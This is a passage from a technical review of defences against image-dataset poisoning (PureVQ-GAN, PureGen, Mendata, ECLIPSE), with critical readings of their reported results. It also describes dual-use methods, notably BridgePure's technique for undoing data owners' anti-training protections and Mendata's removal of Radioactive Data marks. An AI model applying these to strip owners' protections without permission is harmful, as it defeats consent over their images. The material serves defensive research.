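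This approach can also work without a GAN. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server records the first 25 or 30 versions of the shared model. It then adjusts 100 synthetic samples until training on them moves the model from one recorded version to a later one. The server makes these samples once and uses them to score clients for the rest of training. On CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients malicious, the clustering version of the filter made no errors against a distributed backdoor attack, and missed 6% of malicious clients when some of them used a different attack. The recorded versions must be reasonably clean, so the server first groups the clients' models and keeps the largest group, which assumes that most clients are honest.

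### A discriminator on its own

Smutny (2025) dropped the synthetic data and used only the discriminator. He trained a separate GAN for each MNIST digit on 1,000 clean images, then used its discriminator to check whether new images labelled with that digit belonged to that class.

Checking labels with discriminator scores worked well for some wrong labels and not at all for others. The discriminator for 0 scored real zeros clearly higher than other digits, but the one for 4 scored 1s and 9s above real 4s. It had been trained to tell real 4s from its own generator's attempts, not from other digits.

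For perturbed digits, Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean images. Every discriminator caught all the poison once *ε* reached 0.2 or 0.3. But an average splits a symmetrical set of scores in half, so the filter probably also flagged around half of the clean images. An *ε* of 0.2 is also a shift of 51 levels out of 255, while typical clean-label poisons stay within 8 or 16. Smutny accepts the false alarms as extra work for a human reviewer and recommends the discriminator only as a first check alongside other methods.

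### Deleting or replacing what the filter flags

All these schemes remove suspect data, but a defender with a generator could also replace it with new images. Suppose a pool has 50,000 samples, 500 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 90% of the poisoned samples and 5% of the clean ones. It flags 450 poisoned samples and 2,475 clean ones (5% of 49,500), so about 85% of the flagged samples are clean.

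| | Original pool | After deletion | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean originals | 49,500 | 47,025 | 47,025 |
| Poisoned | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Generated | 0 | 0 | 2,925 |
| Total | 50,000 | 47,075 | 50,000 |
| Poisoned share | 1.00% | 0.106% | 0.100% |

Replacement leaves the same 50 poisoned samples as deletion does, and the extra images dilute them only slightly. Whether 50 are enough to cause harm depends on the attack. The defender gains a 6% larger pool, which is unlikely to matter much when there are already 47,000 real images.

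Replacement is easier to justify if the false alarms fall mainly on one class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of frogs, so if all 2,475 false alarms were frogs, deleting them would remove about half the class. Generated frogs would restore the balance between classes. But a filter that looks for outliers is most likely to flag unusual frogs, and a generator trained on similar data is least likely to produce those. Generated images also tend to be less varied in general. Running the new images through the filter would be a weak check, since a De-Pois critic has learned to give high scores to images from the same generator.

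Replacement is more clearly useful against flipped labels, because a new image of a truck can replace a frog labelled "truck". But deleting the frog image removes the bad label just as well, and a person could also correct the label. With clean-label poisons, the defender might instead try to repair the flagged image and keep most of its content.

The share of flagged samples that are clean depends heavily on how rare the poison is. At the ratio in De-Pois's main tests, one poisoned sample for every five clean ones, the same detector would flag 7,500 poisoned samples and about 2,080 clean ones, so only 22% of the flagged samples would be clean. The filter would do much worse in a pool with 1% poison, using De-Pois's own inferred rates for clean-label poisons. It would flag about 3,100 clean images, catch 265 poisoned ones and miss about 235.

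## PureVQ-GAN: passing a poisoned training set through a GAN-trained autoencoder

PureVQ-GAN, which Branch and colleagues released as a preprint in September 2025, rebuilds every training image instead of deleting only the suspected ones as De-Pois does, so the defender doesn't have to decide which images are poisoned. It tests replacing poisoned data with GAN-generated data more directly than De-Pois or Defense-GAN, because the classifier trains on poisoned images that a GAN-trained network has rebuilt.

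### Encoding, lookup and decoding

"VQ" stands for vector quantisation, which means replacing a list of numbers with the nearest entry in a fixed catalogue. PureVQ-GAN treats a 32-by-32 photograph from CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. An encoder turns the image *x* into an 8-by-8 grid. Each cell holds 256 numbers and corresponds roughly to a block of 4 by 4 pixels.
2. A lookup replaces the contents of each cell, *z_e*, with the nearest of the 512 vectors in a codebook, which the network has learned in training.
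3. A decoder turns the grid of codebook vectors into a new image *x̂* of the original size, which keeps the original label.

The lookup can remove a small perturbation completely. Suppose each cell held a single number and the codebook contained only 0, 10 and 20. A clean cell of 12 becomes 10, and it still becomes 10 if the attacker shifts it to 14. But if the attacker shifts a clean cell from 14 to 16, it becomes 20 instead of 10, so a change of 2 grows into a change of 10. Branch and colleagues argue that the lookup still breaks the attack in such cases, because a perturbation cannot precisely control which vectors the lookup selects.

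The encoder, codebook and decoder learn together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z_e - \text{sg}[e_q] \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \text{sg}[z_e] - e_q \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{GAN}$$

where *e_q* is the selected codebook vector and "sg" means that the training step treats the bracketed value as a constant. The first term rewards a close copy of the input. The second pulls the encoder's output towards the codebook, and the third pulls the codebook towards the encoder's output. The last term is the original GAN loss, with reconstructions in place of images generated from random codes. The weights are *β* = 0.25 and *λ* = 0.1.

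The defender then passes every training batch and every test image through the finished purifier, so the classifier never receives an original image. The preprint has no experiment that separates the effect of purifying the training images from the effect of purifying the test images. With Narcissus, for example, the purifier may erase the trigger from the training images, the test images or both, and removing it from the test images alone could be enough to stop the attack.

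### Learning from a poisoned pool

The purifier trains on the pool it will later clean, and Branch and colleagues count on the clean 99% to teach the discriminator what natural images look like. The loss gives only partial support to this argument. For a poisoned image, the first term rewards the network for returning the poison along with the picture, and the discriminator's "real" examples include poisoned images too. The optimum of a GAN is the distribution of its training data. Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureEBM*, write that distribution as

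$$p_{data} = (1 - \alpha)\, p_{clean} + \alpha\, p_{poison}$$

where *α* is the poisoned share. A generator that matched it perfectly would produce poisoned images at the rate *α*. So the purifier works only if it is too limited to reproduce the poison, and the narrow codebook is what is supposed to limit it.

### The predecessor, PureGen

PureVQ-GAN builds on *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier defence by largely the same team. *PureGen* purified training images with two kinds of generative model, an energy-based model and a diffusion model.

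An energy-based model assigns each image a number, its energy *G(x)*, which is low for images that resemble the training data. In training, the network lowers the energy of real images and raises that of images it has produced itself. Bhat and colleagues found that poisoned images tend to have higher energy than clean ones. To purify an image, they repeat a small step downhill with some random noise added:

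$$x_{\tau+1} = x_\tau - \Delta\tau\, \nabla_x G(x_\tau) + \sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\; \varepsilon_\tau$$

Here *Δτ* is the step size and *ε_τ* is the noise. Purification normally stops after 150 steps. By then the image is closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version, but it has not changed enough to switch class, so a poisoned image of a horse becomes a slightly more typical image of a horse.

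The diffusion version works like DiffPure, except that the model trains only on the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, so it learns to restore damaged pictures but can't produce realistic ones from scratch. Against a stronger form of Narcissus, this lowered the average poison success rate from 9.12% to 7.14%. The results varied by about 7 percentage points from class to class, so the improvement may be due to chance.

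Both versions of PureGen are slow. On a TPU v3, a Google chip for machine learning, training one classifier took 3,690 seconds, and purifying CIFAR-10 took another 923 seconds with the energy-based model or 4,181 with the diffusion model. PureVQ-GAN needs only one pass per image, and Branch and colleagues report that it is more than 50 times faster than iterative purifiers but give no timings. However, PureGen purifies the dataset once, whereas PureVQ-GAN as described purifies each batch during training. If training goes through the data 200 times, as in PureGen's main experiments, a purifier exactly 50 times faster per image would take four times as long to do all the purification. The defender can avoid this by purifying the images once and storing them, since the network always returns the same output for the same input.

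### Results against three attacks

Branch and colleagues tested PureVQ-GAN on CIFAR-10 against Gradient Matching, Narcissus and Bullseye Polytope. Gradient Matching perturbs 500 images of one class to get a single test image misclassified. Narcissus adds one faint pattern, its trigger, to 500 images of a class. Bullseye Polytope also targets a single test image, but it poisons the small dataset used to fine-tune an existing classifier.

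The table shows poison success rates and natural accuracy as percentages. EPIC is the filter that drops suspicious images during training, and FRIENDS adds optimised noise to every training image.

| Defence | Gradient Matching: poison | Accuracy | Narcissus: poison | Accuracy | Bullseye Polytope: poison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00 | 94.84 | 43.95 | 94.89 | 46.00 | 89.84 |
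| EPIC | 10.00 | 85.14 | 27.31 | 82.20 | 42.00 | 81.95 |
| FRIENDS | 0.00 | 91.15 | 8.32 | 91.01 | 8.00 | 87.82 |
| JPEG | 0.00 | 90.00 | 1.78 | 92.94 | 0.00 | 90.40 |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0.00 | 90.93 | 1.64 | 90.99 | 0.00 | 91.53 |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.00 | 92.98 | 1.39 | 92.92 | 0.00 | 87.52 |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.00 | 92.80 | 1.64 | 94.61 | 0.00 | 91.43 |

The first six rows match the PureGen paper, so only the last row is new. Bhat and colleagues calculated the Gradient Matching figures from 100 poisoned datasets, each with one target image, and the Bullseye Polytope figures from 50. An undefended success rate of 44% means that 44 of 100 targets were misclassified. If PureVQ-GAN was tested on the same cases, the attacks' 0% success rates against it are compatible with true rates of up to about 3% for Gradient Matching and 6% for Bullseye Polytope (at 95% confidence).

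For Narcissus, poison success is the share of test images from the other nine classes that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class once they carry the trigger, averaged over ten choices of class. Some of these errors would happen without an attack, since a classifier with 94.61% accuracy misclassifies 539 of 10,000 test images. If these errors are spread evenly over the ten classes, about 54 images are wrongly assigned to each class, or 0.6% of the 9,000 images from other classes. PureVQ-GAN's 1.64% is about one point above that. The differences between 1.39%, 1.64% and 1.78% in the table are small compared with the variation between classes, so PureGen, PureVQ-GAN and JPEG removed this poison about equally well.

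Natural accuracy is harder to interpret. With PureVQ-GAN it was 92.80% in the Gradient Matching experiment and 94.61% in the Narcissus experiment, although 99% of the training images were clean in both and the undefended scores were almost the same. For FRIENDS and both versions of PureGen, natural accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points between the two experiments. Branch and colleagues do not explain the gap for PureVQ-GAN. In a separate test, accuracy rose from about 88% to 92% as the purifier grew from 5 million to 50 million parameters, and improved only marginally up to 300 million, the size used for the main results. These results fit the 92.80% figure better than the 94.61% one.

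The comparison with PureGen is also uneven. Bhat and colleagues trained PureGen's CIFAR-10 purifiers on 70,000 ImageNet photographs from another dataset, CINIC-10, to avoid any overlap with the images to be purified. They describe training on CIFAR-10 itself as a "cheating" baseline. Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the poisoned pool and incorrectly say that this matches PureGen's protocol. The training images were almost exactly the ones PureVQ-GAN later had to rebuild, which probably helped its accuracy. PureGen also differs in leaving test images unpurified.

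### Plain JPEG compression does nearly as well

JPEG compression, commonly used for photographs, also divides an image into blocks and rounds away fine detail, but it needs no training. With JPEG, the attack success rate was 0% for Gradient Matching, 1.78% for Narcissus and 0% for Bullseye Polytope. Accuracy was lower than with PureVQ-GAN, by 2.8, 1.7 and 1.0 points respectively.

The JPEG row combines three quality settings, because Bhat and colleagues picked a good one for each attack after seeing the results. Quality 25, the strongest compression they tried, gave the figures for Gradient Matching. They used 75 for Narcissus and 50 for Bullseye Polytope. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to choose one setting, and 50 would have been a good choice:

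| JPEG quality | Gradient Matching: poison | Accuracy | Narcissus: poison | Accuracy | Bullseye Polytope: poison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00 | 90.00 | 1.67 | 90.15 | 0.00 | 88.93 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 91.70 | 1.70 | 91.83 | 0.00 | 90.40 |
| 75 | 2.00 | 92.73 | 1.78 | 92.94 | 4.00 | 90.11 |

With quality fixed at 50 for all attacks, JPEG is only about one point less accurate than PureVQ-GAN on two of them. The gap for Narcissus is 2.8 points, but that depends on the unexplained 94.61%. These gains are small for a purifier with 300 million parameters.

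The case for a learned purifier is stronger on other datasets. The next table gives some of PureGen's results, with poison success listed before natural accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test | No defence | JPEG | PureGen, diffusion | PureGen, energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, Narcissus | 62.06 / 86.32 | 18.89 / 81.06 | 4.76 / 79.35 | 7.73 / 82.37 |
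| Tiny ImageNet, Gradient Matching | 26.00 / 65.20 | 10.00 / 60.01 | 0.00 / 50.50 | 2.00 / 63.27 |
| CIFAR-100, Bullseye Polytope | 98.00 / 70.09 | 8.00 / 50.42 | 9.00 / 54.53 | 6.00 / 64.98 |

The energy-based model beats JPEG on both measures in every row. The comparison is a little unfair to JPEG in the first two rows, because Bhat and colleagues reused its CIFAR-10 settings to save computing time. Still, JPEG lets through 92% of triggered images in the worst class of CINIC-10. PureVQ-GAN might also do better than JPEG, but Branch and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10, where JPEG already works.

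### What the discriminator contributes

To test what the GAN part does, Branch and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder without a discriminator. It still gave a strong defence, but the rebuilt images were noticeably blurry and the classifier became less accurate. The preprint gives no figures for this experiment.

Other results support the view that the codebook removes the poison. A codebook of 64 vectors was enough to bring poison success close to zero. Enlarging it to 512 improved accuracy, but 2,048 vectors added little more, and the network used only 500 to 600 of them. Poison success also stayed near zero for every size of network. JPEG compression, which has no discriminator, also removes these poisons by rounding.

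So the GAN makes the reconstructed images more faithful to the originals, but the defence would exist without it. This differs from the "replacement" idea, in which poison disappears because the generator can only produce clean images. It also differs from one of the preprint's explanations, that the discriminator rejects perturbations because they look unnatural.

Branch and colleagues say that a continuous autoencoder, which has no lookup, can pass on subtle poison, but they don't report testing one with a discriminator. A narrow continuous autoencoder might also work.

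PureGen offers another hint that purification needs little knowledge of the pictures being purified. Bhat and colleagues trained purifiers on faces, flowers, aircraft and other unrelated datasets, then used them on CIFAR-10. All of them protected strongly against Narcissus. Natural accuracy fell slightly with the energy-based model and more with the diffusion model. Even public diffusion models for butterflies and anime drawings did comparably well. A photograph of a truck, poisoned or not, lies far outside the distribution of butterfly pictures, so the models probably remove poison by smoothing and redrawing fine detail, and a closer match to the dataset mainly helps to preserve the content.

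### Can the reconstruction be nearly lossless?

Branch and colleagues report that PureVQ-GAN's output is nearly lossless, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 40 decibels. PSNR measures how close two images are:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{RMS error}}$$

The RMS error is the square root of the mean squared difference between the two images' pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a closer match. At 40 decibels, the RMS error is 2.55 levels, which is very hard to see. They put PureGen at 35 to 38 decibels, an error of roughly 3 to 4.5 levels.

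The figure seems doubtful given how little information the decoder receives. Its input is a grid of 64 cells, each containing one of 512 vectors. Since 512 = 2⁹, each cell carries at most 9 bits, and the whole grid carries at most 64 × 9 = 576 bits. The raw image has 32 × 32 × 3 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, about 43 times as many. The decoder must reconstruct each block of 48 pixel values (384 bits) from 9 bits and whatever it can infer from the neighbouring blocks. It is unlikely to reproduce a new photograph to within 2.55 levels on average.

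The bit count doesn't rule out 40 decibels on the training images, because a decoder that had memorised all 50,000 would need only 16 bits to identify the right one. The raw images take up about 154 megabytes, and 300 million weights at four bytes each take up 1,200 megabytes, so a network of this size might have room for them. But a decoder that had memorised the images would also reproduce the poison.

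Suppose the attacker has shifted every pixel value by the full 8 levels, and the purifier returns the clean original exactly. The RMS difference between input and output is then 8 levels, and the PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/8), or about 30 decibels. If the PSNR for such an input is above 40 decibels, the RMS difference is less than 2.55 levels, so most of the perturbation must remain. Real poisons do not always use the whole budget, and the purifier could remove a much fainter one without lowering the PSNR below 40 decibels.

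The meaning of the claim therefore depends on which images Branch and colleagues compared, which they do not state. If they compared purified images with the poisoned inputs, a high score would count against the defence. If they compared them with the clean originals of those inputs, a high score would be a real success, but one that is hard to reconcile with 576 bits. They may also have averaged over the whole pool, where 99% of the images were already clean, so the average would be almost no evidence about the poisoned ones. They also do not state whether the purifier had seen the images in training.

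Natural accuracy is a better guide to how much content survives, because it measures how well a classifier performs on test images. PureVQ-GAN lowers it by 2 points in the Gradient Matching experiment, a modest drop but more than one would expect if the pictures were practically unchanged.

### More poison, stronger poison and a poisoned purifier

PureVQ-GAN's published tests use at most 1% poison. Bhat and colleagues tested a stronger Narcissus attack, doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 and poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, so every training image of the attacked class carries the trigger. The table shows average poison success in per cent. "Combined" alternates between energy-based and diffusion steps.

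| Limit and poisoned share | No defence | JPEG, quality 25 | PureGen, diffusion | PureGen, energy-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 1% | 40.33 | 1.82 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 8/255, 10% | 96.27 | 16.95 | 6.38 | 52.48 | 3.75 |
| 16/255, 1% | 83.63 | 11.85 | 5.21 | 7.35 | 4.95 |
| 16/255, 10% | 99.35 | 79.28 | 69.38 | 77.50 | 53.79 |

All the defences look equally good in the first row. The energy-based model has the lowest poison success there, but it fails on more than half of the triggered images when the attacker poisons the whole class, and no method defends well against the attack in the last row. The combined method did best under the stronger attacks, but only after an extensive search for good settings. Results at 8/255 and 1%, the only Narcissus setting in PureVQ-GAN's tests, therefore do not reliably show which purifier will work against stronger attacks.

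A larger share of poison could be a particular problem for PureVQ-GAN because it trains on the same data it cleans. If one in ten images contains the same pattern, the purifier has many more examples to learn it from, and the codebook could end up with vectors that represent it. PureGen's main purifiers avoid this by training on separate data. *ECLIPSE* (2024), a diffusion purifier for training sets, starts from a very small number of clean images.

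Bhat and colleagues tested poisoning the purifier's own training data with Narcissus triggers for all ten classes at once, a harsher condition than PureVQ-GAN's 1% poisoning. When the classifier's data contained triggers of up to 8/255, poison success stayed below 2% on average, whether the purifier had trained on triggers of 8/255 or 16/255. When both the classifier's and the purifier's training data contained 16/255 triggers, poison success with the energy-based model averaged 17.73% and reached 44.15% in the worst class, compared with an average of 8.73% when the model had trained on clean data. In the same comparison, poisoning the diffusion model's training data lowered poison success from 4.61% to 2.90%, but also lowered natural accuracy from 90.31% to 83.74%.

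These results make it plausible that a purifier can learn from data containing 1% faint poison. They also show that poisoning can make a purifier much less effective. The outcome depends on the type of model, and neither of the two models was a codebook autoencoder.

### An attacker who knows the purifier

The PureGen paper also includes an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. A Narcissus attacker normally trains a surrogate classifier, then adjusts the trigger until it strongly affects that classifier. Bhat and colleagues inserted 50 steps of their energy-based purifier into one or both of these stages and computed gradients through it. They tried this for three of the ten classes, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

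The new triggers did not defeat either version of PureGen. Average poison success was between 1.06% and 1.59%, about the same as with ordinary triggers. Without any defence, ordinary triggers succeeded 31.02% of the time for these three classes. Putting the purifier into the second stage alone raised this rate to 46.82%, but putting it into both stages lowered it to 3.04%.

The last figure suggests that the optimisation went wrong. An attacker who accounts for a defence should find a trigger that works at least somewhat better against it, but this trigger hardly worked against anything. Perhaps no pattern within 8/255 survives purification, or perhaps gradients through 50 noisy steps were too unreliable to find one, as happened with Defense-GAN and PixelDefend. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but averaging the gradient over many noise draws, or raising the 8/255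 limit until the attack succeeds, would help.

Branch and colleagues report no adaptive attack on PureVQ-GAN, although they describe its bottleneck as one "that attackers cannot bypass". An attacker could train a similar network on public photographs and look for perturbations that push many cells across the boundary from one codebook vector to another. The lookup has no useful derivative, but the attacker could copy the gradient past it as if it had changed nothing. Networks of this kind are usually trained that way, and BPDA uses the same approximation to attack purifiers. The network also adds no random noise that the attacker would have to average out.

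The attacker would still face two difficulties that don't arise at test time. The defender trains the purifier after the poison is in place, so the attacker has to guess at a codebook that doesn't exist yet. And even if the poison changes which vectors are selected, the classifier must still learn the intended mistake from the reconstructed images. How much protection this gives is an open question. A natural first test would be to repeat PureGen's experiment with a surrogate codebook in place of the energy-based model.

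## Repairing a poisoned pool without a GAN, and removing protection from data

Repairing training images does not require a GAN. JPEG compression came close to PureVQ-GAN on CIFAR-10. Mendata shifts suspect images towards a set of mostly clean ones, and ECLIPSE cleans the whole pool with a diffusion model. Such tools can also remove changes that data owners make to their pictures to stop others from training on them.

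### Mendata: a critic without a generator

Filters such as De-Pois delete clean images along with poisoned ones. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, keep every image and alter the suspect ones. A detector first splits the pool. The images it considers clean become the reference set and go into training unchanged. Mendata then adds a perturbation *δⱼ* to each remaining image *xⱼ*, choosing the perturbations to minimise

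$$W(P_{\text{repaired}}, P_{\text{reference}}) + \lambda \sum_j \lVert \delta_j \rVert_2^2$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images, measured on features that a network pre-trained on ImageNet extracts from them. The second term keeps the changes small. To estimate the distance, Mendata trains a small critic with a slope penalty, as in a Wasserstein GAN, to score the suspect images higher than the reference ones. But Mendata has no generator to adjust, so it changes the pixels of the suspect images themselves:

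1. Train the critic until its estimate of the distance settles.
2. Pick the suspect images with the highest scores (5% of them on CIFAR-10) and change each by one gradient step that lowers its score.
3. Repeat for at most 30 rounds, then double all the perturbations.

At 5% per round, an image receives at most 1.5 updates on average, and some may receive none. The experiments set *λ* to 0, so only the early stop kept the changes small.

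Huang and colleagues tested two versions of Gradient Matching, one aimed at a single target image and one that plants a backdoor. Both altered 1% of the training images by up to 16/255. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the targeted attack succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the backdoor on 89.47% of triggered images. Mendata, using a clean reference set of 4,950 images, reduced these to 0 of 20 and 2.76%. With random noise tuned to give similar accuracy, the targeted attack still succeeded in 4 of 20 trials and the backdoor on 35.76% of triggered images.

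Mendata lowered accuracy by about half a point in these tests, compared with two points for PureVQ-GAN in its own Gradient Matching experiment. However, the two experiments trained their classifiers differently, and a tenth of Mendata's training images were guaranteed to be clean.

### Poison in the reference set

A real detector will let some poison into the reference set. Huang and colleagues simulated detectors of varying quality to measure the effect. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after repair. The image counts are calculated from the detectors' error rates.

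| Clean reference images | Poisoned reference images | Targeted attack | Backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,950 | 0 | 0 of 20 | 2.76 |
| 4,950 | 9 | 0 of 20 | 5.03 |
| 4,950 | 44 | 2 of 20 | 7.48 |
| 14,850 | 0 | 0 of 20 | 2.59 |
| 14,850 | 29 | 1 of 20 | 5.70 |
| 14,850 | 134 | 7 of 20 | 31.94 |

In the last row, 0.9% of the reference set is poisoned, almost the same share as in the whole pool, so making the suspect images resemble that set should remove little of the poison. But the third row has the same share, and the backdoor succeeded only 7.48% of the time there. The number of poisoned reference images therefore seems to matter more than their share, perhaps because the critic cannot learn much from 44 examples.

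Poisoned reference images also reach the classifier unrepaired. They did little harm on their own, since a classifier trained only on the reference set in the last row had a backdoor success rate of 5.02%. Some of the poison in the other images probably survived the repair and added to the effect. The comparison is rough because that classifier was trained on far fewer images and was only 76% accurate.

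The researchers also used a real detector, which keeps the images whose nearest neighbours in feature space most consistently share their label. With 3,000 reference images per class, discarding the other 20,000 images gave 84.24% accuracy and a backdoor success rate of 4.34%. Repairing them with Mendata instead raised accuracy to 89.60%, with backdoor success almost unchanged at 4.99%. Random noise gave similar accuracy but let the backdoor succeed 30.56% of the time. Against the targeted attack, Mendata had no advantage over random noise, as both reduced the attack's successes to 0 of 20.

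The adaptive test was mild. The attacker lowered the perturbation limit from 16 levels to 4 so that the critic would score the poisoned images more like clean ones. Mendata worked only slightly less well, but the smaller perturbations also weakened the attack. A harder test would train a surrogate critic and craft poisons that it scores like reference images. The baselines do not include JPEG compression, the competing defence that needs the least computation.

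### ECLIPSE: a diffusion model trained on a few clean images

Availability poisons usually alter every image in the pool, so no detector could find a clean reference set there. *ECLIPSE* assumes that the defender has a small set of clean images from elsewhere. In the main tests, this set was 4% the size of the training set for CIFAR-10, or 2,000 images, and 1.5% for ImageNet. ECLIPSE needs clean images of the same kind as those in the pool, whereas PureGen uses unrelated photographs.

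The defender trains a diffusion model from scratch on the clean images, then uses it to add noise to each poisoned image and remove it again. The justification is a theorem about the distributions of poisoned and clean images, *p_t* and *q_t*, after noising for a time *t*:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

Here *D_KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. More noise never makes the two sets easier to tell apart. The theorem doesn't establish how much noise is enough, or how much of the picture remains intact after adding it.

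The amount of noise needed varies between poisons. Fine-grained patterns are quickly covered, but patterns that spread smoothly over large areas need more noise. ECLIPSE therefore uses a moderate noise level and deals with the remaining poison in a second module. The module turns each image grey with a probability of 0.4, since smooth patterns mostly affect colour, and adds light random noise with a standard deviation of about 13 levels out of 255.

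Both modules are necessary. EM, a smooth poison, cut a classifier's accuracy to 17.58%. Diffusion alone raised it only to 27.45%, while the complete method raised it to 82.80%. Against SEP, a fine-grained poison that is hard to remove, accuracy was 14.66% with the second module alone, 44.97% with diffusion alone and 82.85% with the complete method.

The paper compares ECLIPSE with ten defences, counting greyscale conversion and JPEG compression separately. Eight of them averaged less than 66% accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10. The table shows the other two. All figures are percentages for a ResNet-18 classifier. The CIFAR-10 average covers nine attacks, including the adaptive one, and the ImageNet average covers three.

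| Defence | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, clean pool | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.17 | 25.93 | 94.95 | 39.3 |
| Adversarial training | 75.63 | 82.76 | 89.57 | 55.8 |
| JPEG | 79.48 | 80.98 | 85.23 | 60.5 |
| ECLIPSE | 83.69 | 82.62 | 90.43 | 60.4 |

On CIFAR-10, ECLIPSE beat JPEG against all nine attacks. On poisoned ImageNet images, the two performed equally. The *ECLIPSE* paper reports a narrow lead for ECLIPSE on ImageNet only because its average includes a clean pool, on which JPEG reduces accuracy more. Accuracy on clean data matters in practice because a defender who cannot detect the poison has to apply the defence whether or not there is any.

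The size of the lead on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, partly because the default settings are those that scored best, on average, in the paper's own trials against the same attacks. Chance may also contribute. The researchers copied the small clean set four times before training the diffusion model and credit this with gains of 4.5 points against EM and 4.9 against SEP. But the algorithm picks training images at random, and picking from five identical copies of a set is the same as picking from one. If the gains are due to chance, differences of several points between runs are normal, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

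In the adaptive attack, the attacker turns the diffusion model's network into a classifier, then looks for perturbations that make images very easy for the classifier to fit, even after greyscale conversion and added noise. ECLIPSE scored 82.62%, close to its average over all the attacks. Adversarial training, which the attack did not target, scored 82.76%. The attack did no particular damage to ECLIPSE, its intended target, so the result is weak evidence of robustness. The attack also never sends an image through the denoising steps, where most of the cleaning happens.

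The researchers acknowledge that ECLIPSE works less well against poisons that blur or distort images without a limit on the size of the change.

### Who owns the data and who changed it

*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also covers five of the poisons that ECLIPSE removes, including EM, but treats them as protection that data owners apply to their own images. The *ECLIPSE* paper classifies AVATAR, which cleans images with a diffusion model, as a defence, while *BridgePure* classifies it as a way of circumventing data protection.

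Whether purifying data is a defence or an attack depends on who owns the data and who tampered with it. A hospital is defending itself if it purifies its own scans before training on them because an intruder has altered them. But if a photographer alters her pictures to protect them before publishing, a company that copies and purifies them without permission is attacking that protection, even if it runs the same program as the hospital. If she later sells the company a licence, it can purify the pictures without wronging anyone.

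In a mixed case, a stranger poisons the photographer's pictures and the company removes the poison without permission. The company has not defeated any protection of hers, but it still has no right to use the pictures. It may not know which case it is in, because the perturbations can be identical and it observes only that its models learn badly.

Huang and colleagues used Mendata to repair poisoned data, and also against Radioactive Data, which lets owners mark images so that a statistical test can reveal whether a model trained on them. With a tenth of CIFAR-100 marked, the test detected the marks in all 20 trials. After they applied Mendata with a clean reference set, the test detected the marks in 4 of 20 trials, and accuracy fell by about three points. The test would give about one false alarm in 20 trials without any marks, so Mendata removed most of the evidence but probably not all.

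Protection can also be easier to remove than an intruder's poison. An intruder can keep the poisoning method secret, but a tool for protecting the public's pictures has to be available to anyone, including people who want to undo its effect.

### BridgePure: learning to undo a protection tool

Wang and colleagues exploit this openness. Their attacker has a large set of protected images and a few unprotected ones of the same kind, such as photos that predate the protection or pictures of paintings taken in a gallery. The attacker submits the unprotected images to the protection tool to get protected versions. Each before-and-after pair shows what the tool does to an image, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the tool works.

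The attacker then trains a diffusion bridge on the pairs. Instead of ending in pure noise, as an ordinary diffusion process does, a bridge starts from the unprotected image and ends at its protected version *x′*:

$$dx_t = \big[f(x_t, t) + g(t)^2\, h(x_t, t, x')\big]\,dt + g(t)\,dw_t$$

The term *f* is a fixed drift, *g* sets the amount of random noise *dw_t*, and *h* pulls the image towards *x′*. After learning to reverse this process, the model can start from a protected image outside its training data and work back to an estimate of the original. The model uses the protected image at every step, so it preserves more detail than a purifier that first covers the image in noise.

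The table shows how accurately a classifier labelled clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on protected or purified images. Training on unprotected images gave 94.01% accuracy.

| Protection | Not purified | AVATAR | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 1,000 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 23.79 | 88.46 | 93.64 | 93.73 | 93.87 |
| LSP | 13.85 | 89.05 | 93.76 | 93.84 | 93.93 |
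| REM | 20.96 | 89.66 | 84.34 | 92.69 | 93.50 |
| TAP | 9.51 | 90.76 | 86.81 | 87.62 | 92.91 |

For seven of the nine protections tested, 500 pairs brought accuracy back to within one percentage point of the unprotected level. REM and TAP were harder to remove, but 4,000 pairs restored almost all the accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with TAP was still about three points below the unprotected level after 4,000 pairs (70.96% instead of 74.27%). The attack also worked on photographs of 100 people's faces. EM had reduced recognition accuracy from 87.84% to 1.72%, and 500 pairs restored it to 87.80%.

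These figures come from the best of up to four settings for each protection, which Wang and colleagues chose to show the worst case for the data owner. An attacker could approximate that choice by holding back some of the pairs to test each setting.

AVATAR's poor results in the ECLIPSE comparison reflect a shortage of clean data more than a flaw in the method. AVATAR scored 27.45% against EM there, compared with 88.46% here. Its scores in the *ECLIPSE* paper exactly match those of ECLIPSE's own diffusion stage for all eight ordinary attacks, so both presumably used the same 2,000 clean images. Wang and colleagues gave AVATAR a model trained on 50,000 clean images.

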